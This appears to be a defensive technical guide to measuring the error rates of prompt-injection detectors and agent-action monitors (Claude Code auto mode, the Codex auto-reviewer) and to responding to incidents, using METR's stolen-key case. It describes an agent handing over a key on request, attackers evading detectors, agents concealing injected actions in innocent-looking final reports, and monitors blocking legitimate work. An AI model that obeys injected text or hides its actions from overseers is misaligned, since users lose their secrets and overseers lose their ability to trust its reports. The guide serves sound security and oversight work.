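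Some of the harmless cases should come from people who didn't build the test. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tried to reduce false alarms on harmless prompts about security by adding similar examples to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written for the benchmark, but many remained on prompts from public collections.

The tester then splits the cases into one set for tuning the detector and another for testing it. Near-copies have to stay in the same set, or the detector can score well just because it was tuned on cases almost identical to the test cases. Shire and Kim therefore grouped every paraphrase and disguised version with its original before splitting.

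Even this isn't enough if all the attacks come from one benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues found that five fixed strings appeared in 99.6 percent of the successful attacks they took from AgentDojo and in none of the harmless sessions. A simple text classifier trained on AgentDojo reached an AUROC of 0.996 on tasks it hadn't seen. The same type of classifier, trained on a different benchmark, scored 0.520 on AgentDojo, which is about chance. A better test is to train the detector on every collection except one and test it on the one left out. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which ordinary splits inflated results by several points compared with this method.

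Finally, the tester runs the whole agent with and without the detector, and counts both the harm prevented and the work wrongly stopped. In Wu and colleagues' test, the approver that saw the trial run cut the share of dangerous tasks ending in harm from 71.6 percent with no approver to 7.8 percent. The agent also safely completed 60.8 percent of the dangerous tasks, up from 17.6 percent, because each block came with a reason that helped it find another way to do the job. Qwen3Guard, another system in the test, blocked none of the dangerous commands or their safe twins.

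### From error rates to precision

Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all examined items that are attacks. For base rate π, recall R and false-alarm rate F,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Suppose a detector with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false-alarm rate examines 100,000 items. The table shows its results when the share of malicious items matches what 10a Labs found among Moltbook posts, and when only one item is an attack. The lower rows add a second check, which examines only the flagged items and keeps 90 percent of the true alarms and 5 percent of the false ones.

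| Per 100,000 items | 1.48% malicious | One attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,480 | 1 |
| True alarms | 1,406 | 0.95 on average |
| False alarms | 985 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 59% | 0.1% |
| True alarms after the second check | 1,265 | 0.86 on average |
| False alarms after the second check | 49 | 50 |
| Precision after the second check | 96% | 1.7% |
| Recall after the second check | 85.5% | 85.5% |

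More than half of the same detector's alarms are correct in one setting, and about one in a thousand are correct in the other. Its AUROC would be the same in both, so a buyer can't learn about this difference from it.

Defenders rarely know the base rate, so they should calculate precision over a range of plausible rates. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this for deepfake defences, and suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share. For an agent, that could mean checking only the tool calls made after it reads a secret.

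A detector's precision also depends on how closely the harmless sessions resemble attacks. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2 percent attack rate, its precision was 11.7 percent if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9 percent if they all resembled attacks.

### When two checks share a weakness

The recall of 85.5 percent is 0.95 × 0.90. This multiplication is correct if the tester measured the second check on items that the first had flagged. If the tester measured each check separately on all items, the multiplication is correct only if an error by one check doesn't make an error by the other more or less likely, both within the attacks and within the harmless items.

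Two checks often make the same mistakes. If both flag quoted attacks in security articles, the second might keep half of the first check's false alarms instead of 5 percent, and precision in the Moltbook example would be 72 percent instead of 96.

Whether two checks miss the same attacks matters more when either one can raise the alarm alone. If one check misses 5 percent of attacks and the other independently misses 10 percent, both miss only 0.5 percent. If every attack that gets past the better check also gets past the other, both miss 5 percent, and the weaker check catches nothing extra. It's safer to combine checks that examine different evidence, such as incoming text and outgoing network connections, and to measure how they perform together.

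### Choosing the threshold

Let p be the probability that an item is an attack, C_miss the cost of missing an attack and C_false the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent costs p × C_miss on average, and raising an alarm costs (1 − p) × C_false. An alarm is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_false is less than p × C_miss, which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a review costs $5 and a missed attack costs $50,000, the threshold is 5 / 50,005, or about 0.01 percent, so an item with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack is worth reviewing.

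By this rule, even the detector with 0.1 percent precision is worth using, because reviewing its roughly 1,001 alarms costs about $5,000, while the 0.95 attacks it catches on average would have cost $47,500. Low precision alone is therefore a poor reason to reject a detector.

Raising precision can also lose more money than it saves. In the Moltbook example, the second check discards 1,077 alarms, of which 141, or 13 percent, are real attacks. That share is far above the threshold, so if each miss costs $50,000, the discarded alarms are worth reviewing, even though discarding them raises precision to 96 percent. With one attack per 100,000 items, about 0.01 percent of the discarded alarms would be attacks. The second check would then save about as much in reviews as it loses in missed attacks, before counting the cost of running it.

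In the formula, C_miss should be the average loss across all missed attacks, including those that fail. If the agent obeys one attack in 100 and each success loses $50,000, the average loss is $500, and the threshold rises from 0.01 percent to about 1 percent. The formula also assumes that the alarm prevents the whole loss. If reviewers recognise only half of the attacks they see, the original threshold doubles to 0.02 percent. An alarm that arrives after a thief has copied a key may prevent even less of the loss.

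The probability p is usually harder to estimate than the costs, because a detector's score isn't the probability of an attack in real use. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless items gives an item a score of 90 percent, which is accurate for that mix. The odds of an attack are then 9 to 1. If only one real item in 100,000 is an attack, the odds fall to about 9 to 100,000, a probability of about 0.009 percent, which is just below the threshold. If one in 10,000 is an attack, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 0.09 percent, well above the threshold.

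A defender who thinks both base rates are equally likely should average the two probabilities. The average is about 0.05 percent, which is high enough to justify reviewing the item. Checking such small probabilities against real data takes tens of thousands of labelled items, which few teams have.

A team also cannot reuse the score threshold after retraining a classifier. Shire and Kim trained one model five times, changing only the random seed, and each time chose the best threshold on the same validation data. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

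Reviewers' time also limits how many alarms a team can check. At five minutes each, 1,001 alarms take about 83 hours. If the team has time for only 100, reviewing one alarm means skipping another whose review might have prevented a loss, so the team should rank the alarms by probability times expected loss and start at the top. The second check helps here because it cuts the list to about 51 alarms while keeping 90 percent of the attacks in it. Reviewers may also check a shorter list more carefully, since the testers in Anthropic's approval study refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated.

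### What a test with no misses proves

If a detector's true miss rate is m, it gets through n independent attacks without a miss with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5 percent for 300 tests gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If a detector misses nothing in 300 tests, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate is about 1 percent. If the true rate were higher, 300 tests without a miss would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The bound is approximately 3/n for n tests, so showing a miss rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 tests without a miss.

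The same calculation applies to false alarms. *Parallax* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0 percent for an agent security system that blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, but the true rate could still be almost 6 percent. In a stricter configuration, the system blocked 18 of the 50, mostly because a classifier trained on injection text misclassified ordinary actions such as writing a file or sending an email.

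Repeating the same attack provides less evidence than testing new ones. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's auto mode with 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound on each model's attack success rate would be about 0.4 percent. If the ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent tests, and the bound would be about 4 percent. The correct bound is probably between the two.

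The result also doesn't show how much auto mode contributed. Without it, the attacks succeeded in only 0.09 percent of attempts on average, so the models had already resisted nearly all of them.

### Reading the figures for deployed monitors

Auto mode is a good case for this method because Anthropic has published both of its error rates. The event is an action the user hasn't authorised, and the unit is a single action. The ranges below are 95 percent confidence intervals, assuming the cases are independent.

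| Error | Published rate | Approximate count | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a harmless action | 0.4% | 40 of 10,000 real tool calls | 0.3–0.5% |
| Misses data theft | 5.7% | 57 of 1,000 synthetic attempts | 4.4–7.3% |
| Misses an overeager action | 17% | 9 of 52 real cases | 9–30% |

The false-alarm rate is the most reliable figure, although it comes from Anthropic employees, whose work may differ from other people's. The 17 percent figure is based on so few cases that the true rate could be about half that or nearly double. There are more synthetic attempts, but real attackers may behave differently.

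Auto mode's second stage performs much like the second check in the worked example. It keeps about 5 percent of the quick filter's false alarms, 96 percent of its correct alarms on data theft and 89 percent of its correct alarms on overeager actions. Both stages use the same prompt except for the final instruction, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. But Anthropic measured the two stages in sequence, so the combined rates already include the effect of any errors they share.

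The table shows what these rates would mean for data theft at three assumed base rates.

| Share of actions that are data theft | Precision, quick filter only | Precision, both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 70% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 19% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% |

Even with both stages, most blocks would be mistakes unless theft were quite common. This is tolerable because, according to Anthropic, a false block usually leads to only one retry, in which the agent looks for another approach.

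False blocks add up over a session. If they were independent, a session with 200 checked actions would have a 55 percent chance of at least one false block. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, sees a block of any kind in about 10 percent of sessions. Its sessions may be shorter, or the blocks may cluster in a few sessions.

An independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), *Measuring the Permission Gate*, produced very different rates. They gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous requests, such as clean-up jobs that didn't specify exactly what to delete. Auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. More than a third of all actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without running its classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the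 harmless ones.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because Ji and colleagues chose cases where authorisation was hard to judge. A team whose users often give vague instructions should expect error rates between the two sets of figures. Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode, but replaced its classifier model with one from OpenAI, so their results don't describe the product as Anthropic ships it.

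OpenAI's figures for Codex are harder to interpret. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews actions that would leave Codex's sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

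In OpenAI's usability test, the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of escalated actions and denied the other 0.9 percent. Some of those denials may have been correct, so 0.9 percent isn't a measured false-alarm rate. If nearly all the escalated actions were harmless, the false-alarm rate was at most about 0.9 percent.

Trębacz and colleagues report a recall of 99.3 percent on synthetic prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers recall to 90.2 percent, partly because the reviewer classified some of those cases as too minor to deny. Broadening the definition of the event therefore raises the miss rate from under 1 percent to almost 10 percent. OpenAI doesn't give the number of synthetic cases, so readers can't calculate a range as they can for auto mode.

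### Testing by people who know the detector

To find out what an attacker who has studied the detector could do, the team should give testers its rules, prompts and threshold, let them see which attempts it catches, and record how many attempts they need to evade it. Abbasi and colleagues cut one detector's recall from 77.1 to 3.3 percent by changing a single attacker-controlled feature that several of their detectors relied on. They didn't check whether the altered attacks would still have fooled an agent.

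Testers should withhold some of their attacks from the developers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did this when it tested auto mode with synthetic attacks on coding sessions. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and held back another. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, auto mode caught about half of the held-back attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

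The gain on held-back attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than block the examples it had seen. But a stricter classifier may also block more legitimate work, and Anthropic's account doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the strengthened version. After strengthening a classifier, a team should rerun the harmless cases along with the attacks.

A change to the model or harness also calls for a new test. A new model may propose different actions, and a new harness may change what the detector sees or which actions skip it. The Trajectory Labs results apply to Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, and OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

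New tools can make a threshold unsuitable even if the detector stays the same. When Abbasi and colleagues tested one detector on types of work whose tools it had never seen, its false-alarm rate rose from 12–32 percent to 50–72 percent. A team using a detector should choose the threshold before running a new test. Liu set each classifier's threshold on the same harmless items used to score it, and acknowledges that this favours the classifiers, because in real use the threshold has to be set in advance.

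## Confirming an alert and tracing what was taken

An alarm shows only that an event is worth reviewing. The reviewer then has to establish whether an attack happened and, if so, which secrets the attacker took and whether they can still get in. An attack can last a long time when no alarm goes off, as in a theft from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do.

### METR's stolen model key

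In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal machine rented from Amazon's cloud. The machine held a key to METR's account for publicly available models. The agents' web dashboard, largely written by an AI model, should have required a Google login, but its login check failed open (a fault made it admit everyone). According to METR (2026), the dashboard was open to the internet for several days.

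METR suspects that the attacker searched public lists of newly issued website certificates for names related to AI agents. The attacker asked an agent for its model key and got it. The attacker also added an SSH key to the machine, which could have kept working after someone repaired the dashboard. METR doesn't say whether the agent helped add the SSH key. Over three weeks, the attacker used the stolen credentials for model calls worth about $600,000. METR lost no money, because the model's developer had given it free credits.

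A screen for hostile text might not have caught the request, because it came through the channel the researcher normally used. METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed the heavy use that followed. Each points to a signal that could have revealed it:

| Why METR didn't notice | Signal that could have shown it |
|---|---|
| Staff were used to heavy token use and to odd rate-limit and API errors, many of them spurious | Use of the key that no evaluation or experiment accounts for |
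| The internal dashboard didn't show all users data on rate-limited requests, which the provider rejects because an account has exceeded its allowance | A count of rejected requests for each key, visible to everyone who uses it |
| The credits were free, so there was no natural ceiling, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on the key | An alert based on what the tokens would have cost at list price |

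The first signal is the strongest, because METR's own evaluations could also have caused a burst of errors or a high total. It works best if each project has its own key, because someone can then compare the key's use with the project's planned runs. The theft averaged nearly $29,000 a day at list price. METR doesn't say what its evaluations normally cost, so it is unclear how much this spending would have stood out.

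Signs of the attack would have appeared much earlier on the rented machine. The agent's reply contained a model key, and the list of SSH keys allowed to log in had a new entry. Even before the attacker arrived, trying to open the dashboard without logging in would have revealed the fault. But this was a personal machine, and METR has since clarified its rules on keeping METR credentials outside METR infrastructure.

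Once METR realised that the extra use wasn't part of an evaluation, it traced the use to the researcher's machine. It revoked all the researcher's access, stopped the machine, copied its disk and replaced every credential on it. It then copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. METR and an outside security firm found no compromise beyond the one key. The researcher had no access to sensitive data or unreleased models, which limited what the attacker could have reached.

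### Stop the agent and copy its state

Stopping the damage quickly can conflict with preserving evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends making forensic copies before containment. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre puts stopping ongoing harm first and prefers reversible steps.

| First step | In its favour | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the stolen key | Stops its use from any machine | Warns an attacker who can still reach the host and delete evidence |
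| Cut the host's network connection, then suspend and copy it | Stops outside control and uploads, and preserves files and memory | A key the attacker has already copied still works elsewhere |
| Power off the host | Stops everything running there | Erases the memory and possibly temporary files |
| Keep watching | May reveal the attacker's aims and other victims | Gives the attacker time to reach more systems |

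On the host, it is usually best to cut the network connection first, because this stops a remote attacker and destroys very little evidence. A second person can revoke the key at the same time from a different machine. Someone working alone should start with the host or the key, whichever is doing harm now. In METR's case that was the key, because suspending the agent wouldn't have stopped anyone who had already copied the key.

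For the host, version 0.1 of a playbook from AI Investigations (2026) similarly recommends disconnecting the agent first, then freezing its process or taking a snapshot of its virtual machine, and powering off only if nothing else will stop the harm. Leaving an OpenClaw agent running is risky even without a network attacker, because its next scheduled check may load the hostile text again. If a vendor hosts the agent, the customer can't freeze the machine but can disconnect the agent's tools and revoke their access.

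Restarting the agent to see whether the problem returns can destroy evidence. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined an early 2026 version of OpenClaw that deletes logs more than 24 hours old when it starts. Its records of subagents, which an agent creates to handle part of a task, normally expire after about an hour. OpenClaw stores the logs in the system's temporary folder, which some Linux systems keep in memory, so a power cut can erase them too.

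A team needs a strong reason to delay its response in order to watch an attacker. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, warns that the attacker may gain more access or compromise other systems in the meantime, and advises teams to consult their lawyers first.

### Revoke and replace every credential within reach

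Responders should revoke every credential the agent could have read, even if the logs show it reading only one. File monitors miss some reads, and an attacker with a login to the host can read files without using the agent. Replacing a key that nobody stole takes some time and may interrupt a service, but that usually does much less harm than leaving a stolen key active.

The inventory of credentials, powers and inputs helps here, if someone made one before the attack. Amazon Web Services (2026) warns that the keys and service accounts created for AI systems are often missing from the inventories that responders use. Responders then can't tell what an attacker could reach with a key, how to revoke it, or which business function will stop when they revoke it.

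The attacker may also have taken old credentials. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw stored its Telegram token directly in the main configuration file and kept backups of earlier versions of that file. A token the owner replaced months ago may therefore still be in a backup, and it may still work if the owner never revoked it.

Responders should put replacement keys only on a clean machine, because the attacker may collect any that go onto the compromised host. They also have to look for access the attacker created, such as METR's extra SSH key, because replacing the agent's own credentials doesn't remove it.

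### Rebuild the sequence from text to action

The investigator works from the copies to find out which text led to which action. In OpenClaw, the best record is the session transcript. Gruber and Hilgert explain that each tool call has an identifier that also appears on its result, so the investigator can match a command to its output. Messages from Telegram include the sender's account number and the time.

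Investigators will find it easiest to start with the most certain event and work backwards. In a case like METR's, that event is the first model request that no employee can explain. The attacker must have had the key by then, so the investigator searches earlier transcripts for a reply containing it and reads the message that prompted the reply. If the harness redacts secrets, the search should also cover the placeholders that replace them. The dashboard's web log may show the address the message came from. The investigator then checks later activity from that address to see what else the visitor did.

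Gruber and Hilgert's findings also help investigators avoid several mistakes:

- A deleted session may still exist, because OpenClaw renames the transcript instead of erasing it.
- A message labelled as the user's in a subagent's transcript may come from the main agent.
- A tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript suggests that someone altered the transcript.
- The transcript doesn't preserve everything the model received, and it has no entry for a file that someone edited outside the agent's tools.

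Repeating the attack on a test agent can't fill these gaps reliably, because a model's behavior varies from run to run. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited its checklist file. This is why the Coalition for Secure AI tells teams to keep the model's raw outputs.

### Look for persistence and other affected agents

An attacker who had access for even a few minutes may have left a way back.

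| Where to look | What the attacker may have left | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Login keys and accounts, on the host and at outside services | An SSH key, access token or new user | A list of those the owner recognises |
| Scheduled tasks, in the operating system and in the agent | A job that fetches instructions or code | The job's run history and the session that created it |
| Skills | A new skill, or a changed file in an old one | The hashes of the approved files |
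| Memory files | A false preference or standing order | The session in which the agent wrote each line |
| Instruction and configuration files | Changed orders, permissions, MCP servers or model address | Committed versions or earlier backups |

The instruction files include AGENTS.md, which could carry an attack from one Codex run to the next. OpenClaw's configuration backups record when OpenClaw last changed each version, so an investigator can estimate which permissions applied during the attack. AI Investigations also lists running subagents, cloud deployments, webhooks (addresses that a service contacts automatically when something happens) and any code committed during the incident.

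Investigators then have to check other agents. NIST warns that a team that checks only the known target may let the same incident continue elsewhere. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) cites earlier work in which poisoned configuration survived restarts and spread between agents. Investigators should search the other agents' transcripts, memory and skills for the hostile text's distinctive phrases, its sender and any web addresses it contained. An attacker can change the wording, so investigators should also search network and service logs for the same destinations and for unexplained key use.

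### Rebuild from a clean state

Once an attacker has had access to the host, building a new machine is safer than removing each harmful item from the old one, because the search may have missed something. Any backup used for the new machine has to date from before the hostile text arrived, which may be much earlier than the alert. At METR, restoring a backup of the rented machine from the second week of the theft could have brought back the attacker's SSH key along with the researcher's files.

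Memory is harder to restore because the owner may want to keep what the agent has learned since the last clean backup. A reasonable compromise is to restore the backup and add later entries only after someone has traced them to the owner. The entry point also needs to be fixed before the agent runs again, because a rebuilt dashboard with the same login fault would be just as vulnerable as before.

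### Decide what happened

The evidence should place the incident in one or more of five outcomes.

| Finding | Evidence needed | Not enough alone | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt ignored | The hostile text reached the agent, and complete tool, file and network records show no related action then or later | The agent wrote a refusal | Block the source and check other agents |
| Attempt followed but blocked | A tool call matches the instruction, and the control that stopped it logged the block; no other route succeeded | The tool call returned an error | Remove the text, check memory and look for further attempts |
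| Secret exposed | The secret appears in a message, file, request or image that an outsider could access | The agent read the file containing it | Revoke it, even if nobody has used it |
| Secret used | The service logged an action with the credential that no authorised task explains | An unfamiliar address | Revoke it and review everything it did |
| Code run on the host | Process records show the attacker's command, or the host has a change that only such access explains | A download that nothing opened | Revoke all reachable credentials and rebuild |

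METR's incident fits the rows for an exposed secret and a used secret. Because the attacker also added an SSH key, the response in the last row applies too, whether they added the key through the agent or by another route.

A finding of "attempt ignored" needs the most complete records because it depends on showing that something didn't happen. If network logs are missing for the relevant hour, the team should record the outcome as unknown and respond as if the worst event those logs could have recorded had happened. If the agent had read a production password, for example, this would mean replacing the password.

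### What the agent's own account is worth

Asking the agent what it did can save hours if the agent names a file, message or command to check, but its answer isn't proof.

An attacker may have told the agent to hide what it did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also concealed it. Because of this rule, and because participants knew more about each task than most real attackers would, the results don't show how often agents hide attacks in ordinary use. But they are strong evidence that an agent can carry out a harmful action and then give an innocent-looking report. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) found that a harmless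 summary can also accompany a file in which a malicious tool has hidden secrets.

An agent may also be wrong without any instruction to deceive. If the harness has reset the conversation, the agent can only infer what happened from the remaining files, as the investigator can. The attacker may have planted false memories in those files. The model's recorded reasoning is better evidence because it dates from the time of the action, but Gruber and Hilgert point out that providers such as Anthropic and Google return summaries instead of the full text. They also cite studies in which models often failed to mention what had influenced their answers.

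If the agent says it sent a key to a stranger, the team should revoke the key at once and check the logs afterwards. The team still has to check the logs if the agent says it sent nothing. Investigators should copy the agent's state before questioning it, since each question adds to the transcript and the agent may change its memory while answering.

The same caution applies to a second AI model that helps to read the logs. METR's investigation combined agents with manual work, which is sensible when there are thousands of entries. But the Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target AI analysis tools too. The reviewing agent should therefore work on copies of the logs in a sandbox without credentials, and cite the log entry behind each finding so that a person can check it.
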